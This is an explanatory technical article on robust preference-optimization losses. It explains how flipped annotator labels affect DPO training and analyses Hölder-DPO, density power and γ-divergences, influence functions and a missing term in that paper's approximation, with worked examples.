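# Hölder and power-divergence losses for preference optimization: robustness to flipped labels

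## What do flipped labels do to preference training, and what does "redescending" mean?

Preference optimization tunes a language model with comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the marked one. Developers usually do this after the model has learned from large amounts of text, to make it more helpful or less harmful. The procedure relies on correct marks, but some are wrong because annotators misread, get careless, or click the wrong response.

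In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) introduce Hölder-DPO, a preference-optimization loss that they claim is the first with a provable "redescending" property. The term comes from statistics, where it describes one way an estimate can respond to bad observations.

### The ordinary loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, one labelled preferred (y_w, the winner) and the other labelled rejected (y_l, the loser). The usual account of where such labels come from is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a numerical reward r and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference in reward:

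P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. So the model already allows for honest disagreement. At a difference of 1, about 27 in 100 annotators will pick the lower-reward response without making a mistake.

The older way to use such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the second stage: the best policy (the language model,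 seen as a probability distribution π over responses) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. What remains is the margin,

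g = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

and every term in it comes from the two language models. The fitted probability σ(g) is the probability the policy gives to the label as recorded. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(g) over the dataset, which is logistic regression with the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards.

For one pair, the gradient of this loss is

−β · (1 − σ(g)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

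Gradient descent raises the probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the labelled loser. The gradient weight, 1 − σ(g), sets how strongly each pair affects the parameters. Rafailov and colleagues annotate it "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and in their experiments a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. When the labels are correct, the weight helps by concentrating training on the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

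### One flipped pair

Suppose one label is flipped, so the dataset records the pair with winner and loser swapped. For example, a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, one response gives 100 °C and the other 50 °C, and the annotator chooses 50 °C.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so g = 0 and the weight is 0.5, as it is for every other pair. As the policy learns from the rest of the data to prefer accurate answers, its margin on the flipped pair turns negative. At g = −1 the weight is 0.73, at g = −3 it is 0.95, and at g = −5 it is 0.993. The same pair with the right label would have had weights of 0.27, 0.05 and 0.007 at those points. So the better the policy gets at telling good answers from bad ones, the closer the flipped pair comes to pushing it in the wrong direction as hard as the loss allows.

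At a margin of size m, a flipped pair gets exactly e^m times the weight of a correctly labelled pair, so at m = 3 one flipped pair cancels about 20 correctly labelled pairs of the same kind. If a share ε of otherwise identical pairs carries the wrong label, the opposing gradients cancel and training stops when e^m = (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.2, that gives a margin of 1.39 and a fitted probability of 0.8, however clear-cut the real preference is.

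### A dataset with a share ε of flips

Fujisawa and colleagues describe the whole dataset with a mixture:

observed pairs = (1 − ε) · clean pairs + ε · flipped pairs, with 0 ≤ ε < 1/2.

Here ε is the contamination ratio, the probability that an entry is drawn from a second source that supplies only pairs with swapped labels. This is a special case of a standard model in robust statistics, in which the second source can be any distribution. The limit of one half is needed because swapping every label turns a ratio of ε into 1 − ε, and one cannot tell from the labels alone whether a dataset is mostly right or mostly wrong. At exactly one half, the labels are pure noise, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it.

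How much harm do the flips do? That depends on where they fall. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula for a single comparison. Let η be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response, ε₀ the chance that a label in its favour flips, and ε₁ the chance that a label against it flips. The recorded labels then favour the first response with probability

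q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η).

With enough data and a flexible enough policy, DPO fits q, since the average logistic loss is lowest at the observed frequency. If both flip rates are 0.2 and η is 0.9, q is 0.74. The policy still ranks the two responses correctly, but its margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Equal flip rates below one half always shrink preferences without reversing them, but unequal rates can reverse them. For example, if the first response is shorter and annotators favor longer ones, the flip rates might be ε₀ = 0.4 and ε₁ = 0.1. With η = 0.6, q is then 0.40, and the policy learns the wrong order however much data it has.

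Real training also departs from this idealised limit. A prompt usually appears only once or a few times, so the flips don't average out for each pair, and a large model that goes over the data repeatedly can memorise the wrong labels. Experiments are consistent with this. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safety-related comparisons, and tested on clean data. Every method got worse as the rate rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which let the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair, also reports rapid drops for DPO. Both papers use DPO as a baseline for a competing loss they propose, but the direction of the results is what one would expect from the gradient weight.

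The true ε of a real dataset is harder to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent. For Anthropic HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human judgements on chatbot replies, Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports of more than 25 per cent inconsistent feedback. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that an independent reward model disagreed with the recorded label on 22.9 per cent of 8,000 pairs that the experiment treated as clean, taken from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. The HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback figures are not flip rates as defined in the mixture above. Inconsistency and disagreement include close comparisons on which careful people differ, which the Bradley–Terry model counts as ordinary data, and the reward model also makes mistakes.

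### Five numbers and an outlier

The tool for measuring what a bad observation does to an estimate is the influence function. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let T(P) be the estimate one would get from data with distribution P. Replace a small share s of P by copies of a single value x, look at how far the estimate moves, and divide by s:

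IF(x) = lim (s → 0) [T((1 − s)P + s·δₓ) − T(P)] / s,

where δₓ is the distribution that puts everything on x. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, a set of university course notes, reads it as the effect of adding one observation at x to a very large sample. For small samples he gives a do-it-yourself version, the sensitivity curve: add one point to n existing ones, and multiply the change in the estimate by n + 1.

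The numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 are centred on 10. If we add a sixth number and move it further and further away, three estimators of the centre respond very differently. Each estimator finds the value t at which the pulls of all the observations add up to zero. They differ only in how an observation's pull depends on its distance u from t.

- For the mean, the pull is u itself.
- A Huber estimator, named after the statistician Peter Huber, uses u up to a cutoff (2 in this example) and stays at the cutoff beyond it.
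- Tukey's biweight uses u(1 − (u/6)²)² for distances below 6 and zero from there on. (The 6 is again a choice for this example.) The pull grows at first, reaches a peak, and then comes back down.

| Sixth number | Mean | Huber | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 10.67 | 10.5 | 10.44 |
| 16 | 11 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 10.5 | 10 |

When the outlier is at 13, the mean, the Huber estimate and the biweight agree. When it is at 1,000, the mean has risen to 175, and it would keep rising with the outlier because its influence function, x minus the true mean, has no upper limit. The Huber estimate moves by half a unit and then stops. On its sensitivity curve, a far outlier has an influence of 3 wherever it sits, so the influence is bounded but never disappears. The biweight moves toward the outlier at first, but once the outlier is far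 enough away, it has no effect on the estimate. This is called redescending influence because the curve rises and then falls back to zero.

The DPO loss behaves like the Huber loss here. As a pair's margin goes to minus infinity, its gradient weight approaches 1. A flipped pair's influence is therefore bounded, provided that the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded too, but the pairs that most strongly contradict the policy get the largest weights.

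Ignoring outliers has drawbacks. With the sixth number at 1,000, the biweight's pulls also add up to zero at t = 1,000, where the five good numbers are all too far away to count. A search that started there would stay there and ignore the good numbers, so the answer can depend on the starting point. Robust estimators also tend to waste information when the data are clean. Nagy calculates that the median has only about 63 per cent of the mean's efficiency on normally distributed data. The median becomes more efficient than the mean once roughly 10 per cent of the observations come from a normal distribution three times as wide.

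### Three claims that sound alike

Bounded influence does not imply that influence vanishes for extreme points. The Huber estimator in the table, for example, has bounded influence but does not redescend. Neither property implies that the estimate stays stable under heavy contamination, which is a different kind of claim.

For example, if we add four numbers to the original five, contamination makes up 44 per cent of the data. If all four are 1,000, the biweight stays at 10 when started anywhere near 10, while the mean goes to 450. People who praise redescending estimators have this case in mind. If all four are 14 instead, the biweight settles at about 12.3, further from 10 than the mean, at 11.8. A value of 14 is wrong but not extreme, and within that range the biweight treats bad numbers much like good ones.

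The influence function predicts this poorly. For the biweight at 14 it is about 1.8, so a first-order calculation at 44 per cent contamination predicts a shift of 0.8. The real shift is 2.3, nearly three times as large. The function is a derivative at zero contamination, so it doesn't account for the contaminating points' growing influence as the estimate moves toward them. Nagy notes that the approach is inherently infinitesimal, and that some estimators are robust when judged by their largest influence but not by their largest bias for a given share of contamination, or the reverse.

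The literature on preference losses conflates these claims. The abstract of the Hölder-DPO paper requires a robust objective to yield "identical model parameters even under severe label noise" and calls this property redescending. The paper's formal definition is narrower. It requires the influence of a flipped pair to go to zero as the reward of the response wrongly recorded as the loser goes to infinity. This applies to pairs where the policy gives the recorded label a probability near zero, such as a pair about the boiling point of water. Many flips will not be of this kind. When two responses are close in quality and the annotator clicks the wrong one, a good policy may still give the recorded label a probability of 0.4, and such a pair corresponds to the numbers at 14.

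## How do power divergences discount improbable observations?

Power divergences reduce the influence of observations to which the fitted model assigns a low probability. Tukey's biweight instead ignores a number beyond a set distance from the centre. Preference labels have no such distance, but the model gives each label a probability that can be used in its place. Statisticians have worked on power divergences since the 1990s, and Hölder-DPO applies them to preference pairs.

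### From maximum likelihood to the density power divergence

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters θ under which the observed data are most probable. It also minimises a kind of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distribution p and the model density f_θ:

KL(p, f_θ) = ∫ p log p − ∫ p log f_θ.

Only the second integral depends on θ. Replacing it by an average over n observations gives −(1/n) Σ log f_θ(xᵢ), the usual negative log-likelihood. The DPO loss is the case where each observation is a preference label with probability σ. At the minimum,

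Σ u_θ(xᵢ) = 0, where u_θ(x) = ∇ log f_θ(x).

The score u_θ(x) is the direction in which x moves the parameters. Every score enters the sum with the same weight, even when the model assigns x almost no probability.

Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones (1998), in *Robust and Efficient Estimation by Minimising a Density Power Divergence*, proposed a different distance:

d_γ(p, f_θ) = ∫ [f_θ^(1+γ) − (1 + 1/γ) p f_θ^γ + (1/γ) p^(1+γ)], with γ > 0.

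As γ goes to zero, this divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At γ = 1, it is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. *Robust and efficient estimation of nonparametric generalized linear models* (2022) describes the family as a smooth bridge between maximum likelihood and least-squares fitting of densities. The last term does not involve θ, and the middle term is an average of f_θ^γ over the data, so one can compute the loss directly from a sample, whereas earlier robust methods based on the Hellinger distance first needed a smoothed estimate of the data's density.

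Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1/n) Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^γ u_θ(xᵢ) = ∫ f_θ^(1+γ) u_θ.

On the left, a power of the model density now multiplies each score. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and an unknown centre, and γ is 0.5. Relative to an observation at the centre, one at distance u has a weight of exp(−u²/16), which is 78 per cent at a distance of 2, 37 per cent at 4, 11 per cent at 6 and 0.2 per cent at 10. An observation's influence on the estimate rises up to a distance of about 2.8 and then falls towards zero, much like the biweight's but without a sharp cutoff.

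The right-hand side corrects for the weights also discounting good data. It is zero by symmetry in the example above, but usually it is not. Without this correction, estimating the standard deviation of a normal distribution at γ = 0.5 would give 0.71 times the true value, even on clean data. The correction makes the equation unbiased when the model is correct, as *Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence* (2014) notes.

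### What the discount costs

Discounting improbable observations loses some information when all the data are genuine. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, measured this loss for Poisson regression, a model for counts. They reported efficiency relative to maximum likelihood. At 84 per cent efficiency, for example, a method needs about 19 per cent more data to reach the same precision. In one simulation with 50 observations, the slope's efficiency was 98.8 per cent at γ = 0.1, 93.7 per cent at 0.25, 84.3 per cent at 0.5 and 64.8 per cent at 1. In another, with 100 observations and expected counts that grew along the sample, it fell from 98.2 per cent at γ = 0.1 to 22.9 per cent at γ = 1.

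The loss of efficiency depends heavily on the model. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) estimates failure rates for items that engineers inspect at intervals while increasing the stress on them. In its running example, the two estimated log-rates still have efficiencies of 92 and 96 per cent at an exponent of 1. Small exponents lose little efficiency in all of these examples, which agrees with the original claim by Basu and colleagues that values near zero give considerable robustness with little loss of efficiency.

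### The γ-divergence

Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008), in *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination*, studied a close relative, which other statisticians had introduced in 2001 under a different name. (This is Hironori Fujisawa, not Masahiro Fujisawa, the first author of the Hölder-DPO paper.) The γ-divergence has the same three integrals as the density power divergence but takes their logarithms:

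D_γ(p, f_θ) = [1/(γ(1+γ))] log ∫ p^(1+γ) − (1/γ) log ∫ p f_θ^γ + [1/(1+γ)] log ∫ f_θ^(1+γ).

The logarithms keep the estimate close to the right answer even under heavy contamination, provided the contaminated data comes from a region where the correct model's density is practically zero. (For preference labels, this is the tail contamination assumption.) If a share ε of the data comes from that region, it adds almost nothing to ∫ p f_θ^γ, so the integral is about 1 − ε times its value on clean data. The logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, which does not move the minimum.

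The factor 1 − ε remains in the density power divergence and shifts the balance between its terms. Suppose 20 per cent of the data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is replaced by infinitely distant outliers. With the centre known and γ = 1, minimising the density power divergence gives a standard deviation of 1.18, while minimising the γ-divergence gives exactly 1. The density power estimate of the spread has bounded influence but does not redescend, because even an infinitely distant outlier moves it.

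### The Hölder family and the function φ

Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, put both divergences into one family. For a data distribution p and a model density q, define

h = ∫ p q^γ / ∫ q^(1+γ) and S(p, q) = φ(h) · ∫ q^(1+γ).

The Hölder divergence is S(p, q) − S(p, p). The ratio h compares the average of q^γ over the data with the average expected if the model were right. It equals 1 when p = q. If a share ε of the data lies where q is close to zero and the model fits the rest, h is about 1 − ε. This is relevant to estimating the contamination ratio, which Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013) aim to do in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*.

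The function φ has to meet two conditions:

- φ(1) = −1
- φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ) for every h ≥ 0

The condition at h = 1 sets the score of a perfect fit to S(p, p) = −∫ p^(1+γ). The lower bound ensures that no wrong model scores better. It implies that S(p, q) ≥ −(∫ p q^γ)^(1+γ) / (∫ q^(1+γ))^γ, and the right-hand side is at least −∫ p^(1+γ) by Hölder's inequality, which gives the family its name.

Choosing φ(h) = −h^(1+γ), the lower bound itself, gives a score with the same minimiser as the γ-divergence. Choosing φ(h) = γ − (1+γ)h, the tangent to that bound at h = 1, gives γ times the density power divergence. Every smooth φ that meets the two conditions touches the bound at h = 1 with the same slope, −(1+γ), so the members of the family differ near a perfect fit only in their curvature.

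That curvature determines what happens to extreme outliers. Kanamori and Fujisawa prove that, for general statistical models under some regularity conditions, a Hölder estimator redescends if and only if φ''(1) = −γ(1+γ). The lower bound has this curvature and the straight line has none, which is why the estimates of spread above behave differently. The theorem concerns an observation that moves off to infinity while the model's normalising integral stays fixed. A yes/no label can't move off to infinity, and the model's integral changes from one pair to the next, so the density power form needs a separate check for these labels.

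Preference data also restrict the choice of loss to averages over single labels, because each prompt and pair of responses has its own probability of a "yes" and often only one label. Most Hölder scores cannot be written in that form. Kanamori and Fujisawa show that the exceptions form a small subfamily containing the density power and γ-scores, and that within it only the γ-score redescends in general models.

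### The complete loss for a yes/no label

For a recorded preference there are two possible outcomes. The label comes out as recorded, with fitted probability σ, or the other way round, with probability 1 − σ. The integral ∫ q^(1+γ) is therefore a sum of two terms, and the density power loss for one pair is

L = γ[σ^(1+γ) + (1 − σ)^(1+γ)] − (1 + γ)σ^γ.

The same integral can be hard to compute in other settings. Ghosh and Basu have to compute it numerically for Poisson regression, because a count has infinitely many possible values. In a model of the response text, it would run over every possible response. Here the outcome is only the label, so the exact correction takes almost no computation.

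To get the gradient weight, differentiate L with respect to σ and multiply by σ(1 − σ), the derivative of σ with respect to the margin g. The terms combine to

−dL/dg = γ(1 + γ)[σ^γ(1 − σ)² + σ(1 − σ)^(1+γ)].

Dividing by the constant γ(1 + γ), which only rescales the step size, makes the weights comparable with DPO's:

| Margin g | Fitted probability σ | DPO (γ → 0) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
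| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.445 | 0.287 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.242 | 0.086 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

At a margin of −10, the gradient weight is near its maximum under DPO but close to zero under the density power loss. So for a yes/no label the density power weight returns to zero, although the density power estimator does not redescend in general models. The weight returns to zero here because the normalising term is computed from the same pair, so its gradient also vanishes as the margin grows in magnitude.

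The discount also applies to correct labels. Without the constant, the weight factors into (1 − σ) · [σ^γ(1 − σ) + σ(1 − σ)^γ]. The first factor is DPO's weight, and the bracket is the discount, which stays the same when σ and 1 − σ are swapped. A flipped pair at margin −m and a correct pair at margin m therefore get the same discount, so the flipped pair still has e^m times the weight of the correct one, as under DPO. If the dataset held many copies of one comparison with a fifth of the labels flipped, training with either loss would stop at a fitted probability of 0.8. Any benefit over DPO must come from comparisons that share parameters but have different margins, because pairs with margins near zero then supply more of the total gradient.

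Larger exponents don't always discount improbable labels more. The loss is 2(1 − σ)² − 1 at γ = 1 and 3(1 − σ)² − 1 at γ = 2. Both are squared error up to constants, so they have the same minimiser. When γ exceeds 1, the gradient for improbable labels is dominated by the term σ(1 − σ)^(1+γ), which shrinks only in proportion to σ.

The variance formula in Ghosh and Basu's paper gives the efficiency that the density power fit loses on clean yes/no data. The fit loses none, whatever γ is, when the bracket has the same value for every comparison, but it loses some when the margins differ. For example, if half the comparisons have a true probability of 0.6 and half have 0.95, and a single coefficient scales all the margins, the efficiency is 86 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 58 per cent at γ = 1.

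### Earlier work on mislabelled yes/no data

Ghosh and Basu treat logistic regression as one case of a general method for regression models, and their estimating equation contains the gradient weight above up to a constant. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, dealt with flipped labels directly and used the γ-divergence. In the notation of preference pairs, their loss is

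−σ((1+γ)g)^(γ/(1+γ)),

where σ(·) is the logistic function. Its gradient weight, again without a constant, is σ((1+γ)g)^(γ/(1+γ)) · [1 − σ((1+γ)g)]. For improbable labels this shrinks like e^(γg) for any γ, so larger exponents keep increasing the discount. At γ = 1, a pair at margin −3 has 14 per cent of the weight it would have at margin 0, compared with 34 per cent under the density power loss. At γ = 2 the figures are 0.8 and 34 per cent.

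Hung and colleagues let the chance of a flip depend on both the true label and the features. They show that the observed labels are then a mixture of correct labels and draws from a biased coin, and that the γ-divergence works well if the coin's contribution to the loss hardly changes with the parameters. When "yes" and "no" labels flip equally often at every point, that contribution becomes constant as γ goes to infinity, so they conclude that a large γ gives consistent estimates however the flip rate varies with the features.

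This guarantee covers only which answer is more likely, not how much more likely, because in the limit their criterion only counts how often the label agrees with the sign of the margin. Multiplying every coefficient by ten would not change that count. *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression* (2018) also points out that the result assumes a sufficiently large γ. At any finite γ, a flipped pair again has e^m times the weight of its correctly labelled counterpart. Hung and colleagues argue that their method, unlike models with a constant flip rate, discounts only labels that disagree with the fit, but this is true only of the factor they call the weight. The rest of the expression reduces the influence of confident, correct labels even more.

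The simulations are more encouraging. Hung and colleagues drew 500 cases at a time from the medical measurements in the Pima diabetes dataset, generated labels from known coefficients and flipped some of them. With flip rates of 5 per cent for one class and 10 per cent for the other and γ = 2, estimates of three coefficients with true values of 1, −1 and 1 averaged 1.01, −1.00 and 1.01 over 500 runs. Estimates of one coefficient with a true value of zero averaged −0.13.

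They then flipped labels in four patterns and compared how accurately several methods predicted the clean labels. At low flip rates, a logistic model with a built-in constant flip rate did best and the γ-method came close. At high rates, the γ-method did best under all four patterns, beating the density power version even when the latter's exponent was tuned on clean data. A model that wrongly assumed that flips were concentrated near the decision boundary sometimes did worse than ordinary logistic regression. However, these are linear models with nine coefficients, so they cannot fit individual wrong labels the way a large language model can.

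On the real Pima data, the γ-method generally gave wider confidence intervals than ordinary logistic regression, yet blood pressure and insulin were significant predictors of diabetes only under the γ-method. Hung and colleagues attribute the difference to cases that the method discounts as possibly mislabelled. They identify these cases only as candidates, so the diagnoses may have been wrong or the linear model may have fitted those patients badly.

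Density power estimators designed specifically for the Bradley–Terry model seem to be missing from this literature. However, a Bradley–Terry model with one reward per item is a logistic regression in which each comparison has a feature of +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so Ghosh and Basu's equations apply unchanged. The formulas for the loss and its gradient weight also carry over to DPO through the chain rule, with the policy's margin in place of the linear one. Ghosh and Basu's efficiency and consistency results are harder to carry over because they assume a fixed, modest number of coefficients and a growing dataset.

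## How does Hölder-DPO turn the divergence into a training loss?

For a yes/no label, the integral in the density power divergence is a sum of two terms, but the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues train with contains only one of them. They treat DPO as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, replace that divergence with a member of the Hölder family, and then approximate the integral with an average over the training pairs. At the γ they use, this approximation makes the loss discount improbable labels much more strongly than the exact integral would. Because of the approximation, Hölder-DPO also doesn't reduce to DPO as γ goes to zero.

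### DPO as a matching problem

Let s be a preference pair (x, y_w, y_l) and p_D(s) the distribution of clean pairs. Because DPO is a maximum likelihood fit, Fujisawa and colleagues treat it as matching σ(g(s)) to p_D(s) by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then replace this divergence with Kanamori and Fujisawa's Hölder score, using σ(g(s)) in place of the model density. The score's integral becomes ∫ σ(g(s))^(1+γ) ds over preference pairs.

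However, σ is the probability of a label given the prompt and the two responses, not a density over preference pairs. It sums to 1 over the two possible labels of each comparison, so its total over 10,000 comparisons is 10,000, whereas a density over pairs must sum to 1 across all possible pairs.

A full model of the data would multiply σ by the probability that this prompt and these two responses occur. DPO can ignore that factor because the logarithm turns it into an added constant. Under a power, the factor would remain as a weight that differs from pair to pair. To avoid this, one can compare only the label distributions, separately for each comparison, and then average over comparisons. The integral then runs over two labels instead of all possible pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues keep the integral over pairs, which is why they have difficulty with it.

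### Why the density power form?

The Hölder-DPO paper considers two members of the Hölder family, the density power form and a form equivalent to the γ-divergence, which it calls the pseudo-spherical score. The paper uses the density power form because it also aims to estimate the contamination ratio.

If the flipped pairs contribute almost nothing to E[σ^γ], the average of σ^γ over the data, the model has to match (1 − ε)p_D rather than p_D. Following Kanamori and Fujisawa, the authors multiply the model by a scale factor ξ, which can absorb the 1 − ε. In the pseudo-spherical score ξ cancels, so the data can't determine it. In the density power form it remains:

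−(1+γ) · ξ^γ · E[σ^γ] + γ · ξ^(1+γ) · ∫ σ^(1+γ) ds.

The scale factor ξ isn't used in training, though; the authors calculate it only afterward. The paper's definition of the final objective has ξσ on the left-hand side, but the formula on the right omits ξ, which amounts to fixing it at 1.

### From an integral to an average

With ξ at 1, two terms are left, −(1+γ)E[σ^γ] and γ∫σ^(1+γ) ds. The first is an average over the data and needs no approximation. Fujisawa and colleagues call the integral in the second "generally intractable" and replace it with the average of σ^(1+γ) over the N training pairs. The loss for one pair is then

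ℓ = −(1+γ)σ^γ + γσ^(1+γ).

At γ = 2, the value used in the paper, the loss is −3σ² + 2σ³. It falls from 0 when the model gives the recorded label no probability, through −0.5 at σ = 0.5, to −1 when the model is certain of the label. The loss on any label is therefore at most 1 above its minimum. DPO's loss has no upper bound, and is 4.6 at σ = 0.01 and 9.2 at σ = 0.0001.

The approximation also means that only the density power form with a fixed ξ gives a usable loss. Let A be the average of σ^γ over the training pairs and B the average of σ^(1+γ). If ξ were free during training, its best value for a given policy would be A/B, and substituting that into the objective gives −A^(1+γ)/B^γ. The minimum of this expression is −1, which it reaches whenever all the fitted probabilities are equal. Before training, every pair has a fitted probability of 0.5, so training would start at the minimum and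 stay there. The pseudo-spherical score has the same problem, because this expression is that score with the integral replaced by the average. This argument follows directly from the formulas but is not in the paper, which argues against the pseudo-spherical score only on the basis of ξ.

### The training recipe

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) offer the loss in their public code repository, *HolderDPO*, as a direct replacement for the line of code that computes DPO's. A DPO program already computes the margin, so the Hölder-DPO version only has to combine the averages of σ^γ and σ^(1+γ) instead of averaging −log σ. It needs no second reward model, clean validation set or additional passes through the network. Because the loss is a plain average over pairs, it also works on small batches without adjustment.

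The authors use γ = 2 and β = 0.1. They first train the reference model for one epoch on the prompts and preferred responses, then train the policy for three epochs with the preference loss. They use the AdamW optimizer, a standard variant of gradient descent, with an effective batch size of 32. The other settings are the defaults in TRL, a library for this kind of training.

### The gradient weight

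Differentiating ℓ with respect to σ gives −γ(1+γ)σ^(γ−1)(1 − σ). Multiplying by σ(1 − σ), as for the complete loss, gives the gradient weight:

−dℓ/dg = γ(1+γ)σ^γ(1 − σ)².

| Fitted probability σ | Margin g | DPO, 1 − σ | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0486 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.9 | 0.0486 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

The weights in each column matter mainly relative to one another, because AdamW divides its steps by a running measure of gradient size, so a constant factor such as γ(1+γ) has little effect. A label at σ = 0.01 has about twice the weight of one at σ = 0.5, where the model is undecided, under DPO, but only about 1/640 of the weight under Hölder-DPO.

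The weight is largest at σ = γ/(γ+2), which for γ = 2 is 0.5, the value at which every pair starts. At first, then, the loss treats correct and flipped labels the same, as DPO does. It can begin to discount a flipped label only after training on other pairs has shifted the policy against that label. In the boiling-point example, correct labels on similar questions would first have to make the policy favor accurate answers, while the flipped pair pushed it the other way, with its maximum weight at the start. The flipped pair's margin would then fall, and its weight would drop to 0.23 at a margin of −1, 0.012 at −3 and 0.0003 at −5.

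With β = 0.1, the policy must change a lot to reach the discounted region. For σ to reach 0.1, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, relative to the reference model. Modest changes at each token can produce a shift this large, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time). If both responses have 100 tokens, a relative shift of about 25 per cent at each position is enough. The discount therefore depends on how far training has moved the policy as well as on how wrong the label is. On very short responses or early in training, an obviously wrong label may still have nearly its full weight.

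The same reduced weight applies to any label with a low probability under the policy, including correct ones. If the policy has learned the wrong answer to a question and gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, DPO weights that pair by 0.99. Hölder-DPO weights it by 0.0006, so the pair barely corrects the policy. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO's weight to concentrate training on such mistakes. Hölder-DPO loses most of that correction because its loss treats a correct label that the policy gets wrong the same way as a flipped label.

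The influence formula in Fujisawa and colleagues' theory weights a flipped pair's effect by σ^γ(1 − σ), with one factor of 1 − σ instead of two. This is correct for the objective before the approximation, where the pair enters only through E[σ^γ] and the integral doesn't depend on the data. Once an average over training pairs replaces the integral, each pair enters that term too, which subtracts σ^(1+γ)(1 − σ) from the pair's weight. The difference is negligible for improbable labels, since 1 − σ is close to 1, but at σ = 0.9 the loss in the code gives a pair a tenth of the weight in the formula.

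### The missing term

When the outcome is the label, the integral that the authors approximate is exactly σ^(1+γ) + (1 − σ)^(1+γ), as in the complete loss. Statisticians routinely treat yes/no data this way. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) applies the density power divergence to vectors of outcome probabilities, so the integral is a finite sum. *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression* (2023), whose predictors are whole curves, also gives each response a yes/no distribution conditional on its predictors.

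The average over training pairs includes only the recorded labels, so it drops (1 − σ)^(1+γ). If γ = 2 and the model assigns the two responses probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the exact sum is 0.001 + 0.729 = 0.730, whichever response the annotator picked. But the pair contributes 0.001 to the average if the annotator picked the less likely response, and 0.729 if they picked the more likely one. The average therefore depends on the label, although the integral it approximates should depend only on the model.

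More data doesn't fix this. Suppose many annotators label the same comparison, a share q of them prefer the first response, and the model gives that preference a probability of σ₁. The average then tends to

q · σ₁^(1+γ) + (1 − q) · (1 − σ₁)^(1+γ),

while the exact value has no q or 1 − q in it. Averaging over data weights each outcome by how often it occurs, and the integral in the divergence has no such weights.

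Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, listing the "coarse approximation" among the paper's limitations. They suggest importance sampling as a more precise method, which corrects an average by dividing each term by the probability of drawing it. But they say it is difficult to choose a suitable distribution to draw from when fine-tuning a language model, and they leave this to future work. Preference labels don't require importance sampling, since adding γ(1 − σ)^(1+γ) to ℓ gives the complete density power loss.

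With the extra term included, the complete loss at γ = 2 has a gradient weight of 6σ(1 − σ)², which is 1/σ times the weight in the table. For a label at σ = 0.9 the two weights are close, at 0.054 for the complete loss and 0.049 for Hölder-DPO. At σ = 0.1 the complete loss gives 0.486, ten times as much as Hölder-DPO, and at σ = 0.01 it gives 0.059, a hundred times as much. So at this setting, most of Hölder-DPO's down-weighting of very improbable labels comes from the approximation rather than from the density power divergence itself.

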